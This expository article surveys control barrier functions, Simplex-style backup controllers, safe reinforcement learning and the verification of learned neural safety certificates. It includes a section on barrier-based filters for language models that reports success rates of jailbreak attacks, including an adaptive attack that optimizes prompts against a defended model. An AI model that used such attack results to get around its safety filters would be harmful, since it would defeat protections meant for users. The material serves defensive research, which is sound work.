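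*Braking within Barriers* (2025) calls the states with h ≥ 0 a constraint set until h meets the CBF condition, and uses a backup manoeuvre to find a safe subset for vehicles with limited inputs. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes verifying a CBF as notoriously difficult for nonlinear systems with tight input limits. Kim recommends that authors state the exact set they claim is safe, say whether the claim covers the time between updates, and show that a permitted input exists at every state in the set.

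## Putting an invariant set around a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries inputs whose effects nobody knows yet, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its controller, called a policy, to increase that reward. The policy is usually a neural network too large to verify by inspection.

A safety filter can protect a system controlled by a learned policy. The safety proof depends only on the filter, the model and the invariant set, so the policy that proposes the inputs can be arbitrarily complex.

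### A verified controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could run new control software without trusting it. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified baseline controller takes over when safety is at risk. The baseline controller can keep the system safe only from certain states, which form its recoverable region. If the baseline controller for the car is full braking, the recoverable region is the viability kernel, d ≥ v²/10.

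The takeover must happen while the state is still in this region. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses barrier certificates to find the region. At each decision, the method computes which states the system could reach under the advanced controller before the next decision. If any of these states might lie outside the region, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

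Suppose the car makes ten decisions per second and can accelerate at up to 5 m/s². By the next decision, a car travelling at 20 m/s could be 2 m closer to the wall and moving at 20.5 m/s, and it would then need 42 m to stop. The baseline controller therefore takes over when the gap falls below about 44 m, rather than 40 m. Yang and colleagues applied the method to a water tank pump and to a car that must obey a stop sign.

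### Safe during training, or only afterwards

A filter can make a trained policy safer, as in Kim's simulation with moving obstacles. This does not show that a filter can keep training safe. Training often takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but if a real machine has to learn by trial and error, the filter must work from the first input, when the policy is still random and the model may be poor.

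Learning the dynamics from data weakens both guarantees, because the data may be misleading. Safety then holds only with high probability, even if the filter's calculations are exact.

In 2014, Anayo Akametalu and colleagues addressed safety during training by computing a safe set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, using data to estimate how large the disturbances could be. The policy could learn freely inside the set, and a safe controller took over near its edge. Jaime Fisac and colleagues extended this approach in 2018 and tested it on a quadrotor. In their version, the safe controller also takes over when new measurements suggest the model may be wrong.

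In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues instead used a Lyapunov function V. Their method starts with a small region V ≤ c in which V decreases for every model consistent with the data. Measurements taken there narrow the range of possible models, which may allow a larger c. In a simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates*, also enlarge a safe set gradually. They repeat the same task many times and use the recorded trajectories to update the terminal set of a predictive controller. An earlier method required each plan to end exactly at a state from a previous run, which made the optimization slow. The new method allows a plan to end anywhere in the learned terminal set, but it assumes known dynamics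 and enough initial data to learn the first such set.

### What a Gaussian process adds

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, put a CBF filter inside the learning process. They use a discrete-time model

x⁺ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

where f and g are known and d is the unknown error of the model. The barrier condition is

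h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − η)h(x), with 0 ≤ η ≤ 1

Each step can reduce the safety margin h by at most a fraction η, so h never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero.

The filter cannot evaluate h(x⁺) without knowing d, but after each step the difference between the actual and predicted states gives a measurement of d. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that turns these measurements into an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and larger far from them.

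Cheng and colleagues use linear functions h = p·x + q. With confidence bounds of k standard deviations, the condition becomes

p·(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) + q − k·Σ|pᵢ|σᵢ(x) ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

The term with μ corrects the model, and the last term on the left is a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The margin has the same purpose as m·|∇h| in the robust condition for a known disturbance limit m, but it varies from state to state and shrinks as data accumulate.

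Suppose a robot must stay left of a wall at x = 5 and updates its velocity u every 0.1 seconds. A sloping floor, which is missing from the model, moves it 0.02 m towards the wall in each step. With h = 5 − x, η = 0.5 and k = 2, the condition is

0.1u ≤ 0.5(5 − x) − μ − 2σ

Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 m before any measurements. Four measurements at the same place, each with an error standard deviation of 0.02 m, reduce σ to about 0.01 m. The table shows the effect on a robot that keeps trying to reach the wall, assuming the estimates are the same at every position.

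| Knowledge of the slope | μ | σ | Speed limit 1 m from the wall | Final distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 0 | 0.1 m | 3.0 m/s | 36 cm |
| Four measurements | 0.02 m | 0.01 m | 4.6 m/s | 4 cm |
| Exact | 0.02 m | 0 | 4.8 m/s | 0 cm |

With k = 2, the bounds have about a 95% probability of containing the true error at a single state. Safety requires them to hold at every state the robot visits. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the probability that all 100 bounds hold would be 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the real probability is higher, but a 95% guarantee for the whole run generally requires a larger k. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues gives invariance with probability 1 − δ, so δ must bound the probability that the bounds fail at any of the relevant states.

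The bounds also depend on how smoothly the designer assumes d varies. For a car that has only driven on dry roads, σ may be small, but the car may still skid when it first drives on ice.

If the actuators are too weak to satisfy the condition, the filter allows a shortfall ε but penalizes it heavily. As long as ε never exceeds ε_max, the larger set h ≥ −ε_max/η is invariant with the same probability. With η = 0.5 and a shortfall of at most 5 cm per step, the robot can go at most 10 cm past the line.

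### A pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In the first, a motor had to balance a pendulum and keep it within 1 radian of upright. The model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. Because the effect of torque is inversely proportional to the mass times the length squared, the model understated that effect by a factor of 2.7.

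The pendulum stayed within the limit throughout training with the filter, but went far beyond it under both algorithms without the filter. The filtered versions also came close to the best possible reward much sooner, while the unfiltered ones found a good controller only some of the time.

In the second simulation, the program controlled the fourth of five cars in a line. It had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from the cars in front and behind. It had a crude model of its own car and inaccurate models of the neighbouring drivers, and random noise affected every car's acceleration. Both filtered algorithms always stayed at least 2 m away from the neighbouring cars, even though DDPG never found a good policy with or without the filter. Without the filter, almost all trials included collisions, even late in training.

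Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer already has a valid safe set. For the pendulum, a valid h must depend on speed as well as angle, as it must for the car at the wall. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, the maximum torque of 15 can change the next angle by only about 0.11 radians. A pendulum at 0.9 radians that is swinging outwards at 6 radians per second moves 0.3 radians in one step, so no permitted torque can keep it within the angle limit.

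### Policies that rely on the filter

A filter can interfere with learning. Suppose a policy proposes moving towards a wall at 3 m/s and the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s. The reward then reflects a speed of 1 m/s, but a learning algorithm that receives only the proposed speed attributes that reward to 3 m/s. Every proposal above 1 m/s earns the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for lowering the proposed speed. After training, the policy may still propose full speed towards the wall, with the filter doing all the braking.

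Cheng and colleagues respond by making the filter's past corrections part of the policy. In each round of training, the program adds the corrections from all previous rounds to the new network's proposal, then filters the sum, so the next policy starts from what the system actually did. In the pendulum simulation, the first policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of the safe region, where the filter held it, but by the last round the filter no longer intervened.

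Storing every earlier correction rule would take too much memory, so a second neural network approximates their sum. Its errors do not affect safety, because the filter acts after the network, but they invalidate a guarantee about the reward that holds when TRPO uses the exact sum.

Another response is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The policy then learns to avoid interventions, but a large penalty can keep it away from the boundary even where the best route follows the boundary. A designer can also keep the filter permanently and accept that the policy relies on it. This is safe as long as the filter's assumptions hold, but if they fail, the policy can't be relied on to keep the system safe.

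The filter may also stop the system from making progress. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar, the filter slows it down as it approaches. The smallest safe change to its velocity doesn't steer it left or right, so it stops in front of the pillar. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such deadlocks among the open problems, along with states where the filter permits no input.

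According to one review, research has moved since 2017 from methods that use a model of the dynamics to methods that learn from experience without one. Since 2022, the most active area has been combining Lyapunov and barrier functions. Without a model, however, a program can learn which actions are unsafe only from examples of failure, which usually have to come from a simulator.

### Learning the safety value from outcomes

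*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents built on large language models. An agent that steers a car or does someone's shopping can cause harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. The usual safeguard blocks actions that look unsafe, but a car at high speed still needs steering after an action is blocked. The paper's system, ReGuard, therefore learns to detect danger and to choose a recovery action.

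ReGuard approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value function V, the largest minimum safety margin that any policy can achieve. Instead of solving an equation on a grid, it learns V by reinforcement learning, using

V = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ·min{ℓ, V⁺}

Here ℓ is the safety margin after the next action, V⁺ is the value from then on under the best later actions, and γ is a number slightly below 1. For a car parked 10 m from the wall, V = 10 is the only solution when γ < 1, but with γ = 1 the equation becomes V = min{10, V}, which every V up to 10 satisfies.

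However, V can be positive in a state that is bound to fail. Suppose the next action leads to a margin of 10, after which a crash with margin −1 is unavoidable. For γ = 0.9, the formula gives V = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. For γ = 0.99, it gives V = −0.89, and the state is correctly classified as unsafe.

In the main test, the agent steers a simulated vehicle around obstacles. It receives a text description of the scene and answers multiple-choice questions about steering. The unsafe set consists of collisions and off-road positions, so the simulator determines safety from the outcome, not from the agent's words. ReGuard receives only the text, while a reference filter trained the same way receives the true state. The table shows the results when each system chose all the actions.

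| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard has only one billion parameters, but it was trained specifically for this task and the two GPT models were not. The GPT models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. When ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail, ReGuard detected the danger in only 56% of cases.

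Pandya and colleagues also paired a good recovery policy with a detector that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. This combination did little better than the detector alone, because the detector had learned the constraint set instead of the viability kernel, so its alarm came too late for any recovery.

In a shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o. In a driving test, it advised a language model playing the driver and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver responded only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But ReGuard was given the correct steering action for each situation and only had to phrase it persuasively.

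No theorem covers the learned value function V. The guarantee would require an accurate simulator, an accurate V and a text description that contains everything relevant to safety.

### When the state is a learned code

A single camera image often cannot serve as the state. It shows how far a car is from a wall but not how fast the car is moving, so it does not determine whether the car can still stop.

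A latent world model addresses this problem by compressing a series of images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and learning to predict the next z. One can then define h(z) and filter the control inputs as usual. But the safety proof covers only the predicted values of z. To extend it to the real car, one must bound the prediction error and show that no safe value of z corresponds to an unsafe situation.

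Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, plan a robot arm's movements in a latent space. A neural network compresses the arm's seven joint angles and the three coordinates of its hand into a vector z of seven numbers. The planner changes z step by step to bring the hand closer to a target, and another network converts each z back into an arm position. The barrier condition therefore uses the planner's steps as its dynamics rather than the physics of the arm.

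The unsafe set contains the values of z for which the arm would hit a cylindrical obstacle. A geometric simulator labels examples of collisions, and the program fits a neural network h to them. In the planner, each step must satisfy

h(z⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(z)

where α is now a number between 0 and 1. If a step violates this condition, the filter moves z⁺ along the gradient of h by an amount that would be exactly right if h were linear, up to a fixed limit. The table gives the results for one fixed obstacle.

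| α | Steps corrected | Reached the target | Avoided collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.2 | 37.9% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

If h were exact and every correction restored the condition, no plan that started safely would lead to a collision, whatever the value of α. Even with α = 0, 11.8% of the plans led to a collision. The barrier method still performed better than a collision classifier, whose best success rate across 35 settings was 63.6%. With four possible obstacle positions, the barrier method succeeded in 83.8% of cases.

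With random obstacles, however, its best success rate was only 33.0%, while a reproduction of the original classifier method reached 70.5% under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh partly attribute the poor result to covariate shift, a difference between the training data and the states encountered in use. The barrier was trained on data from a planner that ignored obstacles, and the corrected planner visited other states, many of them deep in the unsafe region. The condition requires only a gradual return from such states. If α = 0.05 and h starts at −1, for example, h need only reach −0.95 after one step and about −0.6 after ten, so the arm can remain in collision the whole time.

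Ravula and Ramesh judge their results with a simulator that checks every position in the finished plan against the exact geometry, rather than relying on the learned barrier. A cautious user could reject any plan that fails this check.

### Barriers for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treats this as a control system whose state is the text so far, to which both the user's input and the model's output add tokens. The state changes in jumps, unlike a car's, and a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

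Texts of limited length have finitely many states, so in principle one could find the viability kernel by deleting unsafe states one by one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check. This method would also require a definition of unsafe text. *When control meets large language models* (2026) finds that most methods for controlling generated text rely on heuristics instead of formal guarantees.

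Researchers have therefore looked for a more convenient state inside the network. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses the key–value cache as the state. This cache holds the intermediate results the network stores for every token so far. To make the dynamics deterministic, the paper assumes the model always picks the most likely next token. Many deployed systems choose at random among likely tokens, so a guarantee for them would have to be probabilistic.

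*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network h to distinguish the hidden states of safe answers from those of unsafe ones. A hidden state z is the list of numbers that one layer of the language model computes for the latest token. Every token in an unsafe answer counts as an unsafe example, including the harmless words. When h(z) is negative during generation, the method changes z before the model continues.

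The filter computes the correction with the usual quadratic program, using the dynamics z′ = u. This assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction, so it can satisfy the condition wherever the gradient of h is not zero. The theorem applies only to this one-step model. After the correction, the rest of the network chooses a token and computes a new hidden state from it, and the theorem does not constrain that state.

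The method can also combine several barriers in one smooth function,

h = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κhₙ))

The combined barrier h is never larger than the smallest hᵢ, so h ≥ 0 implies that every hᵢ ≥ 0. For 14 barriers and κ = 100, h is at most 0.026 below the smallest hᵢ. The share of harmful answers from one model fell from 22.8% to 0.9% with barriers for 14 kinds of harm.

Tran and colleagues also tested four models on prompts designed to bypass their safety training. They trained the barrier on nine types of attack and tested it on new harmful requests using the same types. They included an adaptive attack, not used in training, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

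| Model | Nine attacks, no barrier | With barrier | Adaptive attack, no barrier | With barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

The adaptive attack found many unsafe answers that the barrier missed, especially on Gemma, where the results also varied widely between runs. A stronger correction blocks more of these answers but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. But it also increased the share of prompts the model refused in a test for excessive refusals from 29.4% to 76.9%, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 55.7% to 37.8%.

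Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well h captures unsafe text and does not extend to the worst case. The people or automated classifiers that label the training answers ultimately define "unsafe", and an automated classifier also scores the results.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a model much closer to the differential equations of control theory. They treat layers as moments in time, so the token vectors move continuously as they pass through the network. The filter adjusts the first token's vector to influence the last one. A smooth classifier gives the last vector a toxicity score, and h is the permitted score minus the actual one. Since the first token affects only the second derivative of h, the filter needs a condition for relative degree two.

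An earlier method used an ordinary CBF, which allows h to approach zero. Singh and colleagues want h to stay above a margin ε and return to a higher level c if it falls below it. They use the barrier Lyapunov function

V = ln(h/(h − ε))

which grows to infinity as h approaches ε, and require

V′ ≤ −β(V − V_c)

where V_c is the value of V at h = c. Unlike the older barrier Lyapunov functions, this allows V to rise when h is above c. With ε = 0.1, c = 0.3 and β = 2, for example, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.12 when it is 0.2, but it may fall at a rate of up to 0.28 when it is 0.4. In the continuous model, h then never falls below the smaller of its starting value and c.

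They tested this in 150 simulated runs with two tokens that move on a circle. The median of the lowest h in each run was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary CBF. Part of this difference arises because only the new filter had to maintain a margin. Lowering the permitted toxicity score from 0.5 to 0.4 would give the ordinary filter the same margin.

h fell below the margin of 0.1 in 1.3% of the runs, although the theorem rules this out in continuous time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps caused this, but they did not test smaller ones. They also state that their guarantees do not apply to deployed language models, which have a limited number of separate layers and choose tokens one at a time. They leave even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to future work.

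## Learning the certificate itself, and checking it

A filter around a learned policy needs a known function h. Sum-of-squares programs can find one for polynomial systems of moderate size. For other systems, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as h or B. These networks can take almost any shape and do not require polynomial dynamics. But a certificate must satisfy its conditions at every state, and training only fits the network at sampled states.

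### Training on sampled states

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, train a policy and a barrier certificate B together. They want B ≤ 0 on the initial states, B > 0 on the unsafe states and B′ ≤ −B everywhere. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates these conditions. A typical loss adds three averages:

- max{0, B(x)} over sampled initial states
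- max{0, ε − B(x)} over sampled unsafe states, for a small ε > 0
- max{0, B′(x) + B(x)} over samples from the whole region

Each term is zero at states where the condition holds. The policy affects B′, so training can reduce the loss by changing either network.

Jin and colleagues use a weaker version that averages over states before taking the maximum with zero, so a margin at one state can cancel a violation at another. For example, the values −3 and 1 average to −1, so the loss is zero even though the second state violates the condition.

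Their loss also includes a Lyapunov-like function that draws the system to a goal. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, a policy trained with this function alone entered the unsafe region in four of five trajectories. When they added the barrier terms, all five avoided it.

Even zero loss at every sample proves little. Suppose the water level in a tank rises by 1 metre per minute, so x′ = 1, starting from 0. The tank overflows at 3 m, so it is clearly unsafe. Yet the function

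B = x − 1.5 − ½·sin(2πx)

has zero loss on samples at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. B is −1.5 at the start and 1.5 at the overflow level. At every sample B′ = 1 − π, or about −2.1, so B′ + B is at most −0.64. Between the samples B rises steeply, and at 1.5 m B′ + B is about 4.1. A trained network is therefore only a candidate certificate until someone verifies it.

One way to verify a learned certificate is to require a margin at each sample. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within τ of a sample, then a margin of Lτ at the samples guarantees that the condition also holds at the states between them. In the tank, B′ + B can change by up to 21 per metre and some states are half a metre from the nearest sample, so the margin would have to be 10.5. The actual margin is only 0.64, so the test correctly rejects B.

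Jin and colleagues propose this test, but in their experiments they use only 500 points per set and a fixed margin of 0.0001. Their pendulum's state space has an area of about 63, so some states must be at least 0.2 from the nearest point. The margin would cover those states only if the tested function changed by no more than 0.0005 per unit of distance. Their drone has six state variables, so a grid of 500 points would have fewer than three along each axis. The simulated trajectories were safe, but the check is too coarse to count as a proof.

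### Counterexamples as training data

When verification fails, it often produces a counterexample, a state where the network violates a condition. The learner adds this state to its samples and trains again, and the verifier checks the new network. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists or when time runs out. Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

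Andrea Peruffo, Daniele Ahmed and Alessandro Abate used such a loop for neural barrier certificates in 2021. The same group's software tool, Fossil, automates the loop for both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates.

For the filling tank, the verifier might return x = 1.5. The learner would then flatten B there, and B would have to rise somewhere else. Since the tank overflows, the loop can never succeed. It can also fail on a safe system if the network is too small or training gets stuck. A successful run gives the same guarantee as any other barrier certificate, provided the verifier is sound.

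### Three kinds of verifier

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula, such as "x is in the region and B′(x) + B(x) > 0", and looks for a state that satisfies it. If it proves that none exists, the condition B′(x) + B(x) ≤ 0 holds throughout the region. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes two such solvers. Z3 can in principle always decide whether a polynomial formula can be satisfied. dReal also accepts functions such as sine and exponential, but it allows a small numerical error. Its proofs that no violation exists are valid, but a violation it reports may be due to that error.

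Mixed-integer programming uses the structure of ReLU networks, whose neurons compute y = max{0, z}. If z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, a variable s that can only be 0 or 1 turns this into linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

The constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The solver can then look for the worst violation. A network with 50 neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of zeros and ones, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying them. Nonlinear dynamics must be replaced by linear bounds, and if these are loose, the solver may reject a valid certificate.

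Bound propagation starts with a small box of states and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the network's output over that box. For the function max{0, x} − max{0, x − 1} with x between 0 and 2, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the difference between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The bounds are loose because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. On the interval from 1.9 to 2, the same method gives 0.9 to 1.1, which is much closer to the true value of 1.

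More refined methods keep linear bounds instead of plain intervals, but they also need small boxes. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) applies one such method to a barrier that depends on four variables. The method certified 35.1% of a random sample of boxes with side 0.1, and 99.6% with side 0.00125. Covering the whole region would take well over 100 billion of the smaller boxes.

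Verification time depends on the size of the network as well as the number of state variables. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, timed the verifier SEEV on barriers for a satellite with six state variables. SEEV took 50 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It returned no answer within two hours for eight layers of 16 neurons. It rejected a network with sixteen layers in 6 seconds, because a single violation is enough to reject a barrier.

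### Kinks and tangent cones

A ReLU network is linear on each of many polyhedral regions. Where two regions meet it usually has a kink and therefore no gradient, so the test h′ ≥ 0 on the boundary has no meaning there. Software usually assigns max{0, z} a derivative of 0 at z = 0, but this can make the test wrong. For example, the network

h = max{0, y} − max{0, −y}

is just a complicated way to write h = y. At y = 0 the convention gives both terms a derivative of 0, so the computed h′ is zero on the whole boundary. The test passes even for y′ = −1, which takes the state straight out of the set.

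Hongchao Zhang and colleagues returned to Nagumo's tangent cone in 2023 because it does not require a gradient. They used Bouligand's version, which takes a different form wherever linear regions meet. Their method therefore examines every combination of regions that share a boundary point. If ten regions meet at a point, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

Ren and colleagues use Clarke's cone instead, which leads to the same conclusion about invariance when f is locally Lipschitz. For the robot outside the corner of a building, the function h = max{−x, −y} has one linear region for each wall, so checking each wall once, including the corner, is enough.

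In general, h = w·x + b in each linear region, with a different w and b for each. Ren and colleagues prove that the set h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if

w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in the region

for every region that contains a proper piece of the boundary. Ten regions that meet at a point now require at most ten checks. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the boundary and that the set has no parts without volume.

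To find the regions, the algorithm takes one state with h > 0 and one with h < 0 and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from region to region through shared faces. This finds every relevant region if the boundary is connected. For linear dynamics, each check is a linear program. For nonlinear dynamics, the algorithm first searches for a violation by numerical optimization, and if it finds none, it uses dReal to try to prove that none exists.

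Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can also prove a ReLU barrier invalid. In the earlier method, the exact condition inside each region involves strict inequalities, which optimization software cannot handle. Replacing them with non-strict ones makes the test more demanding than necessary, so a valid barrier can fail it.

They tested 24 networks on four systems. The table shows a selection, with running times presumably in seconds.

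| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Ren and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | Valid, 3.9 | Valid, 24.1 |
| 2 | 128 | Invalid, 205 | Unknown, 198 |
| 3 | 96, 96 | Valid, 19,686 | Out of memory |
| 4 (linear) | 16 | Valid, 9.6 | Unknown, 286 |
| 4 (linear) | 48 | Valid, 9,993 | Out of memory |
| 6 | 8, 8 | Valid, 348 | Unknown, 4,381 |
| 6 | 12, 12 | Invalid, 31,113 | Out of memory |

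The new method settled all 24 cases, while the earlier one settled only five, each with two state variables. Seven of the 24 networks were invalid. But the running time still grows quickly. For the linear system, tripling the number of neurons multiplied it by about 1,000. The last network in the table has only 24 neurons and took almost nine hours, if the times are in seconds.

### Learning from recorded data

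In 2020, Alexander Robey and colleagues learned control barrier functions from expert demonstrations. They required h to be positive at the recorded states and negative in a layer around them. The expert's recorded input must satisfy the CBF condition at each state, which shows that a suitable input exists there. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) classes this among the methods that use Lipschitz margins to extend the guarantee from the samples to the states between them. The result is a proof if the samples are dense enough and the Lipschitz constants are correct, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

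Strong and colleagues reduce this number by choosing a simpler kind of function. They divide the state space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with the sampled states as corners, and let B be linear on each triangle. Any such function is also a ReLU network. For a discrete-time system, each corner x of a triangle must satisfy

B(x⁺) − γB(x) + bLc < 0

Here x⁺ is the recorded next state, and γ ≥ 0 can differ between triangles. The last term is the margin, where b bounds the gradient of B, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and c measures the size of the triangle, including differences between the recorded inputs. With b = 1, L = 2 and c = 0.05, the margin is 0.1. The optimization enforces these inequalities as constraints instead of penalizing violations, so no separate verification is necessary.

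The method needs only samples and a valid L, not a model of the dynamics. Strong and colleagues suggest estimating L from data if necessary, but a finite sample gives only a lower bound on L, because the system might change faster between the samples. With an estimated L, the guarantee therefore depends on the estimate being valid. Strong and colleagues demonstrate the method on systems with two state variables.

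### One barrier for many agents or obstacles

A single barrier for a hundred drones would have to depend on the states of all of them. In 2021, Zengyi Qin and colleagues instead trained one network, shared by every agent, that takes the agent's own state and the states of its neighbours within a certain radius. GCBF+, by Songyuan Zhang and colleagues, extends this approach with graph neural networks, which accept any number of neighbours and obstacles.

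According to Bhave and Khound, neither group verified its learned certificates. GCBF+ includes a theorem that a function satisfying its conditions guarantees safety for any number of agents, but nobody has shown that the trained network satisfies those conditions. Strong and colleagues describe Qin's guarantee as probabilistic.

Bhave and Khound study a similar shortcut for obstacles. They train one barrier in coordinates relative to a single obstacle and apply it to every obstacle on a map. This can fail if the coordinates omit something that affects the motion. For example, an aircraft that approaches an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. From above, it can brake with its engine, which may be much stronger. A barrier whose inputs include distance and speed but not the direction of approach cannot distinguish the two cases.

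A test of this used a simulated aircraft that flies in a vertical plane. From below, the barrier without the direction led to collisions from 16 of 65 starts where braking could have prevented one, compared with 5 for a barrier that included the direction. From above, there was almost no difference.

To detect such omissions in advance, they count the independent numbers the coordinates must contain. Describing a spherical obstacle and a drone with 12 state variables takes 16 numbers. Moving both together in any of three directions, or turning both about the vertical axis, does not change the problem, which reduces the count by four, to 12. A set of nine coordinates was therefore too small, and the barrier trained on it satisfied the CBF condition at only 69.6% of sampled hovering states near its boundary. With a set that contains all 12, the share was 99.1%.

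If the coordinates determine their own rates of change, a barrier verified for one obstacle is valid for every obstacle in the same family. The drone then stays safe until it leaves the verified region of states, provided some input satisfies the constraints for all obstacles at once. Bhave and Khound assume such an input exists. They also check the barrier only at sampled states or boxes, so the trained network does not fully meet the conditions of their theorem.

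In simulations on 48 maps, the drone never hit an obstacle in 576 runs from rest. But the controller also simulated each input before applying it and braked if necessary. No proof covers these safeguards, and without them 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision. A hand-designed barrier with well-chosen gains was equally safe in these tests, although it accepted only 27 fast starts, compared with 48.

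### What random samples can prove

If 3,000 independent random samples show no violation, one can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of states violate the condition. The share of unsafe trajectories may be much larger, because many trajectories can pass through the same few states. For the filling tank, let B be −1 at low levels and 1 at high levels, rising between them over a 3 mm band. The condition B′ ≤ 0 then fails only in this band, which is 0.1% of the tank's height. There is a 5% chance that all 3,000 samples miss the band, even though the water crosses it every time the tank fills.

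Sampling whole trajectories supports a more useful claim and needs no certificate. If 3,000 simulated runs from random initial states all stay safe for an hour, then with 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of initial states drawn the same way will stay safe for an hour in the simulator.

Neural supermartingales involve probability in a different way, because the system itself is random. A network represents the nonnegative function B whose expected value must not rise. Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) train such networks in a loop with a verifier, which checks a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. The verifier must also bound the expected value of B at the next state. It can divide the range of the noise into cells, multiply each cell's probability by the largest value B can take for noise in that cell, and add the products.

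The grid check needs a margin, so B must fall in expectation by a fixed amount at every grid point, but a nonnegative function cannot keep falling forever. One solution is to require the decrease only until the system reaches a target region. The certificate then gives a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state. If verification succeeds, this bound is as rigorous as one from a polynomial certificate, and both depend on the assumed noise distribution.

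### Checking the certificate while the system runs

Most states a verifier examines never occur in operation. For example, a six-dimensional grid with 100 points per side has 10¹² points, but a trajectory as long as one side passes only about 100 of them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate only near the current state, while the system is running.

At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time. This calculation requires a model and limits on the inputs, but no knowledge of the controller. If the region includes unsafe states, the monitor checks the barrier condition on the parts of the boundary inside the region. If it finds a violation, it issues a warning so that a backup controller can take over.

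The monitor must give its warning while the system still has time to reach safety. If the monitor receives a measurement every ε seconds and the system needs T seconds to reach safety, the prediction must cover T + 2ε seconds, and the calculation must finish within ε seconds. For a car that needs 4 seconds to stop and takes ten measurements per second, the prediction must cover 4.2 seconds.

In the satellite simulation, with measurements every 100 milliseconds, the calculation averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, even for predictions 20 seconds ahead. The theorem requires every calculation to finish in time, so a low average is not quite enough. The monitor also found violations in the network, which SEEV could neither verify nor refute in two hours.

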